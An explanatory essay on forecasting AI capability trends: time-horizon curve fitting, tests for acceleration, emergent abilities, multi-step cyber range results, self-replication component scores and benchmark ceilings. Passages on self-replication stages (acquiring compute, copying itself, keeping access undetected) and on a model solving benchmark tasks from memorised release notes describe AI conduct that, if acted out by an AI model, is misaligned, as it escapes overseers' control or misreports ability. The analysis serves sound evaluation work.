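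Results from later models don't yet show whether the trend is accelerating or doubling steadily. Ten months after publication, the accelerating curve gives an 80% horizon of 78 minutes and steady doubling gives 70 minutes. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was a little over an hour, which is too imprecise to distinguish between them.

*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a post on LessWrong, fitted four shapes for the growth of ability to METR's results on individual tasks: a straight line (exponential growth in the time horizon), two accelerating curves and one that saturates. All four fitted about equally well. The straight line reached a one-month horizon in September 2028 and the faster accelerating curve in November 2027, while the saturating curve almost never reached it. The post also tried a curve that becomes infinite on a particular date, but the data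 did not move the estimate of that date away from the author's prior. A METR researcher replied that data back to 2019 would favour the straight line or a slight acceleration. The author refitted with the older models, and the four shapes still fitted about equally well.

### A fairer comparison

An analyst can avoid most of these problems by settling four things in order.

1. **Scale.** The analyst chooses the scale before fitting and scores every curve on it. For horizons the natural choice is the logarithm, which Epoch AI also uses, because measurement errors are roughly proportional to the horizon. The scale affects what a bend means, too. If human time stops tracking difficulty on longer tasks, which Nguyen and Fithian leave open, horizons could bend while ability rises steadily.
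2. **Held-out models.** The analyst fits each curve to the earlier models and scores it on the later ones. Leaving out scattered task results, as the LessWrong post did, mainly tests how well a curve fills gaps. METR's assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max describes a suitable forecast, in which METR projects an upper bound on performance six months ahead.
3. **Measurement limits.** A horizon beyond the reliable range of the suite counts as "at least 16 hours", and estimates from two suites need a model that took both.
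4. **Surviving curves.** The analyst publishes a date for every curve that the held-out models have not ruled out, including curves that never reach the target.

Held-out tests can favour either a saturating curve or one without a ceiling. *Saturating Scaling Laws for Equational Discovery* (2026) tracked how much simple simulated systems discovered over 500 rounds. A saturating curve fitted the full runs better, but when the fit used only the first 100 rounds, a power law without a ceiling predicted the rest better in all five runs. The saturating curve's bend came too early, much as the sigmoid's did with METR's data. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) trained small language models to look more steps ahead. There, the saturating curve did better in all four runs, both on the data it was fitted to and on the final 30% of training stages.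 The results may differ because these runs had already slowed visibly.

A report of the surviving curves for METR's series might look like this. Each curve starts from Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon in February 2026, with a doubling time of four months, and the target is a working month of 167 hours. The plateaus are illustrative values from the range that Claude Mythos Preview's result does not rule out.

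| Curve | Horizon in February 2027 | Reaches 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 10% shorter | 125 h | March 2027 |
| Exponential | 96 h | May 2027 |
| Sigmoid, plateau 500 h | 82 h | July 2027 |
| Sigmoid, plateau 200 h | 68 h | March 2028 |
| Sigmoid, plateau 100 h | 52 h | never |

A measurement in February 2027 that could be off by a factor of two in either direction would not reliably distinguish even the first row from the last. To do that, evaluators would need many more tasks that take 50 hours or longer, and people to time them.

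## Detecting a change in the pace of progress

The closing projections in the previous section all started from a doubling time of four months. METR's long-run estimate is more than six months, so an analyst has to decide whether progress really sped up, and when, before extrapolating from either one.

### Why a new method can change the slope

The slope of an ability trend is the sum of everything that improves models in a given year, so a new way of building models makes it steeper. The reasoning models of late 2024 did this by giving developers a new use for compute, reinforcement learning, and by letting users get better results with more tokens at run time. Since then, the top score on Epoch AI's index has risen more than twice as fast as the top score among non-reasoning models.

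The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted that the faster pace would ease in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of compute spending.

Suppose models gain 0.35 units of ability a year from older sources, and a new method adds another 0.35 a year for two years and then nothing. Total progress rises to 0.70 units a year, then returns to 0.35. The later trend is parallel to the original but 0.70 units higher, equal to two years of progress at the old pace. An analyst who extended the fast stretch for three years past its end would overshoot by 1.05 units, or three years of progress at that same old pace.

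A new method can also produce a single jump without changing the slope. At first, a jump looks the same as a change in slope. Telling them apart requires results from later models, which stay a constant distance above the old line after a jump but move further away from it if the slope has changed.

### Fitting two pieces

The usual way to look for a change is to fit two straight lines that meet at a break date:

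C(t) = a + s₁ × t + (s₂ − s₁) × max(0, t − τ)

C is ability, or the logarithm of a time horizon, and τ is the date when the slope of C changes from s₁ to s₂. The analyst tries each month as τ, fits the intercept and both slopes by least squares, and keeps the month with the smallest error. The ratio s₂ ÷ s₁ measures the change of pace. With doubling times, the ratio is the old time divided by the new one, so a fall from eight months to four is a ratio of 2.

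Before looking at the data, the analyst should choose the ratio that will count as a change. Someone who has already seen a ratio of 1.8 can easily find reasons to set the threshold at 1.75.

Luck alone can produce a high ratio if the stretch after the break is short. Suppose ability rises by a steady 0.55 units a year and the analyst knows that slope exactly. The table gives the chance that a line fitted to the latest six frontier models, evenly spaced in time, will be at least twice as steep as the true trend. Scatter is the standard deviation of models around the trend.

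| Time from first to sixth model | Scatter 0.05 units | Scatter 0.10 units | Scatter 0.20 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1% | 13% | 28% |
| 6 months | under 0.1% | 1% | 13% |
| 12 months | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 1% |

These chances apply to one check at a date chosen in advance. With a scatter of 0.10, an analyst who repeats the three-month check every quarter for a year has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Searching old data for the best break date also makes false alarms more likely, because the search picks the stretch where chance made the line steepest.

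Simulation can correct for the search:

1. Fit one straight line to the real series and measure the scatter around it.
2. Generate several thousand artificial series with the same model dates, slope and scatter, and no break.
3. Run the whole search on each one, including the choice of break date, and record the ratio.
4. Set the threshold at the ratio that only 5% of the artificial series exceed.

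An analyst who plans to repeat the test as new models arrive should also repeat it in the simulation. A cruder correction is to divide the 5% by the number of checks. With four checks and a scatter of 0.10, the threshold ratio would be about 3 for three months of data and about 2 for six months.

### Epoch AI's test

Ho and colleagues combined many benchmarks into one ability scale and fitted a two-piece trend to its frontier. They counted a change as an acceleration if the second piece was more than twice as steep as the first. They did not correct for having searched for the breakpoint, but they did measure how often the method gives the wrong answer.

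Ho and colleagues first tested the method on synthetic data, in which ability began to rise faster at a date they chose. In a typical set-up, they simulated about 600 models spread over ten years and 30 benchmarks that got harder at a constant rate. They gave each model scores on a random quarter of the benchmarks and kept only scores between 5% and 95%. They then checked whether the method could recover the change from those scores alone.

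With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of pace within two to three months if every model sped up. Raising the noise from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did. Surprisingly, the method detected a fourfold or eightfold increase in pace about as quickly as a twofold one.

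The same method also found accelerations that weren't there. On synthetic data with a steady trend, the false-positive rate averaged 38%, and it ranged from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation window. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that the pace has doubled, and that the test always catches a real doubling. After a positive result, the probability is

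0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.38) = 40%

It would be 64% with the lowest false-positive rate and 32% with the highest. Ho and colleagues therefore suggest using the method to flag possible accelerations for further investigation. They call the method ad hoc and recommend borrowing from sequential testing, a branch of statistics for analyzing data repeatedly as they come in.

On real data, the best fit put the break in April 2024. Ability rose by 0.352 units per year before the break and 0.689 units per year after it, a ratio of 1.95, just below the threshold of 2. This is weak evidence in either direction, because nobody had calibrated the threshold to a chosen error rate and synthetic data with a steady trend exceeded it more than a third of the time.

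The date also fits poorly with the obvious explanation, reasoning models, because it falls several months before the first of them. The fitting method may have shifted the date. If reasoning models caused a sudden jump, a fit made of two connected lines can reach the higher level only by starting to climb earlier. Gregory Lewis suspected that changes in the benchmarks exaggerated the 2024 speed-up, and those changes could also have shifted the date.

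A simpler check supports a change around then. Ho and colleagues extended the trend as it stood at the start of September 2024 and found that it slightly underestimated progress over the following year. Every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. Ho and colleagues deliberately chose a cut-off just before reasoning models appeared, when a miss was especially likely, so the check doesn't show how often such misses happen.

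Ho and colleagues also cite METR's time horizons, whose doubling time seemed to fall from seven months to four in 2024, a ratio of 1.75. But the seven-month figure is for the whole period from 2019 to 2025, which includes some of the faster progress, so comparing only the periods before and after the change would give a larger ratio.

### How the starting date sets the doubling time

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports doubling times for three starting dates and both of its task suites. The last two columns of this table use each newer doubling time to extrapolate from Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025.

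| Models since | First suite | Time Horizon 1.1 | Horizon one year later | Months to reach 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 19 hours | 32 |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 37 hours | 21 |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 93 hours | 14 |

The three rows describe the same frontier, but their projections for one year later differ by a factor of almost five. Each later start gives a shorter doubling time, which is what a real speed-up would produce, though other causes could contribute to the same pattern.

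The estimated doubling time depends partly on where the window begins. METR estimates a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for the first GPT-4, from March 2023, and 3.6 minutes for the November 2023 version. Claude Opus 4.5 is about 6.5 doublings above either one. The doubling time is about five months measured from March but under four measured from November, because the later window leaves out eight months in which the horizon barely moved.

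Estimates from short windows are also noisier. Suppose the horizon doubles steadily every 6.5 months, developers release six frontier models a year, and each measurement has a standard deviation of half a doubling, or a factor of about 1.4. About two-thirds of the time, a fit to two years of models will give a doubling time between 5.7 and 7.5 months, and a fit to one year will give one between 4.7 and 10.6 months. An analyst who tried several starting dates and reported the shortest doubling time would often find an acceleration in a steady series.

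The choice of task suite also affects the estimated doubling time, since Time Horizon 1.1 lowered the horizon estimates for old models and raised those for recent ones. METR's intervals for the doubling times since 2023 overlap, at 129 to 211 days on the first suite and 107 to 161 days on the second. METR published no interval for the doubling times since 2024. All of these estimates predate METR's March 2026 correction to recent horizons, so the shortest doubling times are probably a little too short.

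A separate cyber series also shows a speed-up. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, applied METR's method to hacking tasks with help from ten professional security experts. It found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. Because Lyptus used different tasks, a flaw in METR's suite is unlikely to explain the whole speed-up. The two series probably share many models, though, so they are not independent evidence that the pace will last.

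### The UK institute's cyber estimates

AISI has revised its estimate of the cyber doubling time more than once. In November 2025 it estimated eight months for both the 50% and the 80% time horizons. By February 2026 its estimate for the 80% horizon was 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. Part of that drop may come from the later start date. AISI's 2025 trends report described the eight-month pace for data going back to early 2023, so the newer fit probably left out the slower early period.

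In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 performed well above both trends. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) later described their results as among the largest jumps in cyber capability since it began testing. In May, AISI wrote that it was unclear whether the results were an isolated break or part of a new, faster trend.

That caution was sound because both models appeared in the same month, and two points at one date can show that the level has risen but cannot give a slope. Both models also solved nearly all of the longest tasks in the suite, so AISI could not tell how far above the trend they were. The leave-one-out range of 4.1 to 5.0 months describes only the earlier trend, so it does not help determine what happened after April.

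AISI also fitted a trend to METR's 80% horizons from OpenAI's o1-preview onwards. The doubling time was 4.2 months without Claude Mythos Preview and 4.0 months with it. A trend fitted to a whole series shifts only slowly after the pace changes, so a nearly unchanged doubling time is poor evidence that the pace has stayed the same.

Changes in testing can also produce a break in the trend. AISI raised the token limit for one recent model from 2.5 million to 50 million, and its 80% cyber horizon went from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. That is 2.6 doublings, or about a year of progress at one doubling every 4.7 months. If evaluators had raised the limit partway through the series, progress would have appeared to accelerate even if models had kept improving at the old pace. Keeping the limit low throughout can hide a real acceleration. A test for a break therefore needs the same token budget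 on both sides of the break, and preferably a second run at a larger one.

By December 2026 AISI's wording was much stronger. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes it as saying that there is "no evidence to suggest that this acceleration in cyber capabilities will slow down". The statement came after GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over Zero Energy, a simulated company network. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the network, and the models solved it the first time AISI used it. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, horizons would have slightly more than doubled during those five months.

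The result makes it less likely that April was an isolated jump, since AISI found that GPT-5.6 Sol, released only months before the Astra models, failed on every attempt. But results from one network are not enough to estimate a rate. Neither AISI's list of posts as of late November nor The Jakarta Post's account of the December result includes a newer estimate of the doubling time. AISI's claim of an acceleration is a reasonable judgement based on several large gains, but nobody can yet derive a new slope from it.

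### What to do with one surprising model

Suppose time horizons have been doubling every four months. The last model had a horizon of one hour, so the trend predicts two hours for a model released four months later, but evaluators measure four. The analyst should keep the old fit and add the alternatives beside it, with a forecast for the next models under each:

| Explanation | Four months later | Eight months later | Reaches 32 hours in |
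|---|---|---|---|
| Luck or measurement error, old trend continues | 4 h | 8 h | 16 months |
| One-off jump, old pace continues | 8 h | 16 h | 12 months |
| New pace, doubling every two months | 16 h | 64 h | 6 months |

Writing these numbers down before the next release stops the analyst from explaining away the results. Evaluators can also use them to see what tasks they need to build. AISI's longest narrow task takes an expert 12 hours, so a suite with the same limit could not distinguish between the last two rows after eight months.

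One more model may not be enough to tell whether a surprising result was luck, a one-off jump or a new pace. Suppose the analyst starts with a 50% chance of luck and 25% for each of the other two, and each measurement has a 95% interval of a factor of two either way. If the next model's result is 8 hours, the chances become 19% for luck, 71% for a one-off jump and 10% for a new pace. If it is 16 hours, the chance of a new pace rises to 88%.

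Blending the fits into one number hides this. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a forecast that involved the same choice, made when Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest measured horizon, at about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, but the median forecast was set at 24 hours because the recent pace might have been faster. METR's first suite gave a doubling time of 109 days since 2024, which would have implied about 60 hours, so the adjustment went only about a sixth of the way there on a logarithmic scale. By April, with eight months of the forecast still to run, METR had put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

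Whether to wait for the next model depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose a developer needs safeguards in place before a model reaches a 32-hour horizon, and they take six months to build. If the surprise was luck or a one-off jump, the developer can wait four months for the next result and still finish on time. If the pace has changed, waiting makes the safeguards four months late. Let E be the cost of preparing too early and L the cost of being late, and let p be the probability of the faster pace. Preparing now is the better choice if

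p > E ÷ (E + L)

If being late is nine times as bad as preparing too early, the developer should start at once whenever p is above 10%. The 25% in the example is well above that threshold. If the next result were 8 hours, p would be close to 10%, and starting and waiting would be about equally good.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre followed similar reasoning after the Zero Energy result. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh, the centre's deputy chief technology officer, warned against reading the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But he urged organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours instead of days, take systems off the internet if they don't need to be on it, and disconnect old systems that they can't maintain. He acknowledged that this advice isn't new.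 Organisations would benefit from following it even if the acceleration proved temporary, so E is small.

Errors have different consequences when a doubling time is published, because other people will build the figure into their own projections and an announced acceleration that later disappears is hard to take back. In May 2026, AISI separated the decision to announce a trend from the decision to recommend action. It declined to announce a new trend but told organisations to invest in security immediately.

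## Whether dangerous skills appear gradually or abruptly

Analysts can test for a change of pace only if scores are already rising, which may not be the case for some dangerous skills. If models score zero on a task for years and then complete it within one generation, analysts have no trend to extend until the skill has arrived. Since 2022, researchers have disagreed about whether language models really gain abilities this abruptly or only appear to because of how they are scored.

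### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Wei and colleagues collected dozens of examples by plotting test scores against training compute. OpenAI's GPT-3 models, for instance, scored close to zero on simple arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, and then improved sharply. Wei and colleagues concluded that extrapolating the scores of smaller models could not have predicted such abilities.

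One of their cases shows how a flat trend can mislead. GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of word meanings, even at its largest size. Its developers suggested that the model's basic design might be at fault. Google later scored well above chance with its PaLM model by using about eight times as much compute, without major design changes.

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps come mainly from the scoring. Suppose an answer is five tokens long and the grader accepts only a perfect answer. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and the tokens are independent, its score is

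accuracy = p⁵

Suppose a model gets each token of a five-token answer right independently with probability p, and the answer counts only if all five are right. As p rises from 40% to 60%, 80% and 95%, the score rises from 1% to 8%, 33% and 77%. The average number of wrong tokens falls much more evenly, from 3 to 2, 1 and 0.25.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether sudden jumps in ability depend on how ability is measured, using addition and multiplication problems on GPT-3 models of different sizes. When they counted wrong tokens instead of perfect answers, the jumps became smooth improvement. When they added more test questions, they found that the small models had been scoring slightly above chance, which the original tests were too short to detect. More than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, involved two all-or-nothing scores, one for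 exact answers and one for multiple-choice questions.

Wei and colleagues had already acknowledged that all-or-nothing scoring could disguise gradual gains. They considered this an incomplete explanation, partly because they also saw jumps on multiple-choice tests, where the answer is a single choice. But multiple-choice scoring can also be all-or-nothing. A model that gives the right option a probability of 49% and the wrong one 51% scores 0, while a model with those numbers reversed scores 1. The Brier score, here the squared gap between the model's probability for the right option and 1, moves only from 0.26 to 0.24. Switching to it removed the jumps that Schaeffer and colleagues examined in LaMDA, another Google model family.

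A smooth score found in hindsight does not necessarily help forecast when a skill will appear. Wei and colleagues found that on six of their tasks, the models' prediction error fell steadily while accuracy stayed near chance, but they could not use that error to predict when accuracy would rise sharply.

### Jumps that survive a smoother score

Later work has found abrupt gains that the choice of scoring method does not explain. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval, at many points during training. It scored the answers by accuracy, the probability given to the correct option, and the Brier score. All three improved sharply once the model's loss, its error in predicting text, fell below a certain level. However, the improvement may look more gradual when plotted over time, because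 each further reduction in loss takes more compute.

Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, found a reason average scores stay flat before a jump. As models grew, their scores on hard questions fell and then rose. Scores on easy questions rose, fell and then rose steadily, and at first the two patterns cancelled out in the average. As an invented example, suppose half the questions are easy, and three successive models score 30%, 36% and 30% on the easy half and 26%, 20% and 26% on the hard half. Each model averages 28%. If the next model scores 45% and 35%, the average jumps to 40%. Plotting easy and hard questions separately would have shown scores changing before the jump, and Wu and Lo use such a split to predict where the average will start to rise sharply.

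Small models can also change abruptly internally. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) tracked continuous internal measures, partly in response to Schaeffer and colleagues, and still found discontinuities. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

None of these experiments used dangerous capability suites, and most of the models in the original dispute are far weaker than today's. The point about scoring carries over more directly, because many harmful activities are all-or-nothing. An attack that stops two-thirds of the way through may achieve little. A smoother score can therefore make progress easier to predict without making the harm arrive gradually.

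### Thirty-two steps in a row

Consider an attack with 32 steps that must all succeed. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

chance of completing the attack = p³²

If a run ends at the first failed step, the average number of steps completed is

p × (1 − p³²) ÷ (1 − p)

| Reliability per step | Runs that complete all 32 steps | Average steps completed | Chance that ten runs all fail |
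|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% | 4.0 | 99% |
| 90% | 3% | 8.7 | 71% |
| 95% | 19% | 15.3 | 12% |
| 98% | 52% | 23.3 | under 0.1% |
| 99% | 72% | 27.2 | under 0.1% |

Raising per-step reliability from 80% to 90% halves the failure rate and more than doubles the average number of steps completed before a failure, but an evaluator who counts only completed runs would probably see no improvement. Raising it from 90% to 98% increases the share of runs completed from almost none to about half. At 90% reliability, an evaluator would need 86 runs for a 95% chance of seeing even one success.

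### Steps and completions on "The Last Ones"

"The Last Ones", one of AISI's cyber ranges, has exactly this many steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. AISI publishes both the average number of steps a model finishes and the number of runs it completes. The last column of this table is calculated from the average, using the formulas above.

| Model | Average steps | Completed runs | Completions expected if steps were equal and independent |
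|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 of 32 | 0 of 10 | 22% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 22 of 32 | 3 of 10 | 46% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Chart only | 6 of 10 | |
| GPT-5.5 | Chart only | 3 of 10 | |

The first Mythos checkpoint completed 38% more steps than Claude Opus 4.6, which was released two months earlier. It was also the first model AISI had seen complete the whole task. An analyst who tracked only full completions would have recorded none until April 2026.

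Completion counts are also noisy. A model with a true completion rate of 45% would finish three or fewer of ten runs 27% of the time and six or more 26% of the time, so the counts alone do not show that the newer checkpoint was better. AISI had other evidence that it was, including the first completions of its second range, "Cooling Tower". AISI at first reported two completed runs for GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, and later reported three.

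If the rates really were 30% and 60%, the chain formula would put the two checkpoints' reliability per step at 96.3% and 98.4%. The failure rate per step would have fallen from 3.7% to 1.6%, a little more than one halving, which is a substantial improvement but the kind a trend line can capture.

### Steps that are neither equal nor independent

Claude Opus 4.6 and the first Mythos checkpoint both finished fewer runs than their average number of completed steps would suggest. If all steps were equally hard and independent, the two models together would complete about seven of their 20 runs, and would complete three or fewer only about 5% of the time. The most likely explanation is that some steps are much harder than others.

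Suppose a model attempts a 32-step task and is 99% reliable on 31 of the steps but 30% reliable on the other. Its completion rate is 0.99³¹ × 0.3, or 22%, wherever the hard step comes. The average number of steps completed is 11 if the hard step is the fifth and 25 if it is the 28th. A model can therefore look close to finishing for a long time while one late step holds it back, and a model that seems far from finishing may need only one new skill. If a person helped the model past the hard step, the completion rate would rise to 73%.

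Results at different token budgets also suggest that models get stuck at particular places. A model on these ranges can retry a failed step until its tokens run out, so "reliability" means its chance of getting past the step within the budget. If failures were random slips, more tokens would keep helping. McFadyen and colleagues found that three of five models on "The Last Ones" were still improving at 100 million tokens, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the newer Mythos checkpoint had levelled off. Sonnet 4.5 had apparently reached the limit of its ability, while the Mythos checkpoint's average was high but still short of 32 steps.

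Unlike uneven difficulty, dependence between steps raises the completion rate for a given average number of steps. If a model settles on a good plan in half its runs, with 99% reliability per step, and a poor plan in the other half, with 90%, it averages 18 steps and completes 38% of its runs. A model with the same reliability in every run would also average 18 steps but complete only 29%. Actual completion rates on this range were below what equally difficult steps would give, so uneven difficulty probably matters more here than variation between runs.

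A score of zero also may not show which skill a model lacks. The first Mythos checkpoint failed to complete "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems.

### From no runs to every run

The sharpest jump so far came on Zero Energy, a hardened network on which GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra completed all 11 that were not cut short by an infrastructure fault.

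The same two generations look much closer together on tests with many tasks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra on several suites that the evaluator runs itself:

| Suite | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |

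These are large gains, but GPT-5.6 Sol was well above zero on four of the five rows. Under the chain formula, gains like these could look abrupt on a single range. Raising the completion rate of a 32-step attack from 25% to 75% means cutting the failure rate per step from 4.2% to 0.9%. That is a big improvement for one generation, but much smaller than a jump from no skill to mastery.

Some of the change may have been a new kind of behaviour. Help Net Security reported that the Astra models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. Those ranges had planted routes, so models may have had less need for such behaviour there. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same network that the Astra models faced, so a real difference in problem-solving is plausible.

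AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said he had expected the range to hold for much longer. AISI had been raising its forecasts of cyber progress all year, as CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* reported, and models still exceeded them. Forecasting a single all-or-nothing result is especially hard because a model that is one step from the end and a model that never got started both score zero.

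### Component skills in self-replication

Evaluators have tested the components of self-replication rather than the whole chain. Scores on 11 of RepliBench's 20 tasks rose from under 5% to over 60% in about two and a half years, a gain of at least 3.3 units on the logit scale, or roughly 1.4 a year.

This rise is better evidence that the average score grows gradually than that each skill does. If models went abruptly from never solving a task to always solving it, but at different dates for different tasks, the average would still climb, for the same reason that a suite with tasks of varied difficulty produces an S-shaped curve. The rise does show that analysts had a trend to extrapolate well before any model could do the whole job.

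The 60% figure is a poor measure of whether a model could complete the whole job, because success rates differ so much between stages. The UK AI Security Institute found that the leading models did best at early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to copy themselves onto the new machines and keep their access. If four stages had success rates of 90%, 80%, 40% and 30%, the average would be 60%, but a model would complete all four only 9% of the time, compared with 13% if every stage had a 60% success rate. The tasks are also simpler than the real actions, and a real attempt would have to go undetected. The institute judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

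### Projecting the parts

A forecaster can use the same arithmetic to project success on a chain before any model completes it. This table raises each of the four invented success rates above by 1.4 logits a year, roughly the pace on RepliBench.

| Date | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Average | All four stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A year ago | 69% | 50% | 14% | 10% | 36% | 0.5% |
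| Today | 90% | 80% | 40% | 30% | 60% | 9% |
| In one year | 97% | 94% | 73% | 63% | 82% | 42% |
| In two years | 99% | 98% | 92% | 88% | 94% | 79% |

Someone who ran the whole chain ten times today would have a 40% chance of seeing no successes. A year later, the completion rate would be 42%, and the skill would seem to have appeared suddenly, even though the trends in the table had continued at the same pace.

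The projection depends on scores for each stage. Evaluators get these most reliably by starting a model partway through the chain, because few runs that start at the beginning reach the late stages. AISI has tested the flags on one of its ranges separately, and it plans to give the next version of Zero Energy two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. A network with no planted route has no fixed list of steps to count, but evaluators can still record which parts of it a model reached.

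Multiplying the stage success rates assumes that the stages are independent and that the list is complete. A few full runs can test both assumptions. If the product is 40% but none of 20 full runs succeeds, either the stages interact or the list omits a hard one. The forecaster should then project the missing stage separately, or widen the range of dates if nobody can identify it. The weakest stage deserves the most attention because the completion rate cannot exceed that stage's success rate. Improving stage 4 from 30% to 60% would double today's completion rate, while perfecting stage 1 would raise it by only a ninth.

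A model may also become dangerous well before most of its runs succeed. At a 9% completion rate, an attacker who could keep trying would need about 26 independent attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success. At \$168 per attempt, the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy, those attempts would cost about \$4,400. Real defenders might notice the failed attempts and block later ones, a response that AISI's ranges do not simulate. Against an unmonitored target, a completion rate of a few per cent could already be dangerous.

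## Thresholds that lie near the top of a test

A model can be dangerous even if it fails most of its attempts at a long chain of attack steps. On question sets and short tasks, by contrast, developers tend to put the score that marks a capability threshold near the top, where it is hardest to predict when a model will reach that score.

### Why the mark lies so high

A developer who wants to show that a model is below a threshold needs a test that any dangerous model would do well on. The Frontier Model Forum calls one version of this a bottleneck assessment. Experts name a skill that an attacker could not do without, and the developer checks whether the model has it. If the skill is indispensable, a dangerous model would pass nearly every task that tests it, so a model that fails many of them is probably not dangerous. The developer can make this argument until the score nears the maximum.

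A threshold halfway up the scale would be easier to project but harder to justify. The developer would have to know what score a dangerous model gets on tasks it partly fails, and nobody has such a model to test.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is over the threshold. A model over it would reach the mark 95% of the time, and a model under it 10% of the time. If the new model reaches the mark, the chance rises to 70%. If it doesn't, the chance falls to about 1%. Now suppose that a few generations later, models under the threshold also reach the mark 95% of the time. The chance then stays at 20% whether or not the new model reaches the mark, so the saturated test gives no evidence about whether the model is dangerous.

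### How the ceiling moves the date

Suppose the best model scored 30% a year ago and the best model today scores 60%. For a ceiling L, the steepness of the logistic curve through these two scores is

k = ln(0.6/(L − 0.6)) − ln(0.3/(L − 0.3))

and the time until the curve reaches a higher mark, p, is

t = [ln(p/(L − p)) − ln(0.6/(L − 0.6))] ÷ k

With a ceiling of 100%, k is 1.25 per year. The table gives the time from today in months.

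| Mark | Ceiling 100% | Ceiling 97% | Ceiling 92% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| 80% | 9.4 | 9.9 | 11.2 |
| 90% | 17.2 | 19.3 | 28.2 |
| 95% | 24.3 | 31.5 | never |

The three curves fit both scores exactly. Their dates for the 70% mark are two weeks apart, but their dates for the 90% mark are 11 months apart, and one curve never reaches 95%.

Measurement error also matters more near the top, where the curve flattens. With a ceiling of 100%, the curve rises 2.6 points a month at a score of 50%, 0.9 points at 90% and 0.5 points at 95%. On a suite of 100 tasks, one standard error equals about two months of progress at 50%, three at 90% and more than four at 95%. If the ceiling is 92%, one standard error at 90% equals more than a year of progress.

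Faulty tasks also make progress harder to see. If 8% of the tasks are impossible, a model that solves 90% of the others scores only 83%. In the example, a model first solves 90% of the solvable tasks after 14 months, while an analyst who assumed a perfect suite would expect this after 17. The published score doesn't reach 90% until 28 months, 14 months after the actual crossing.

### Faulty tasks in two coding suites

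Test ceilings are below 100% because the people who write tasks and scoring programs make mistakes. The best evidence comes from two public coding suites that developers have used to track how well models work autonomously.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the suite's 500 tasks, which the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required particular details of the code, such as a function name that the task description never mentioned. In 26 others, the tests checked for features that the description had left out. The remaining seven had other faults.

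If no model could solve those 82 tasks, the ceiling would be 84%. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months, a slowdown that prompted the audit. A model that scored 80.9% and failed all the faulty tasks would have solved 97% of the sound ones. But OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible, and in at least one case the model's reasoning drew on memorized release notes for the software. If the 80.9% also included 31 such tasks, the model would have solved only 89% of the sound ones. At the steepness in the example above, the difference between 89% and 97% corresponds to about a year of progress.

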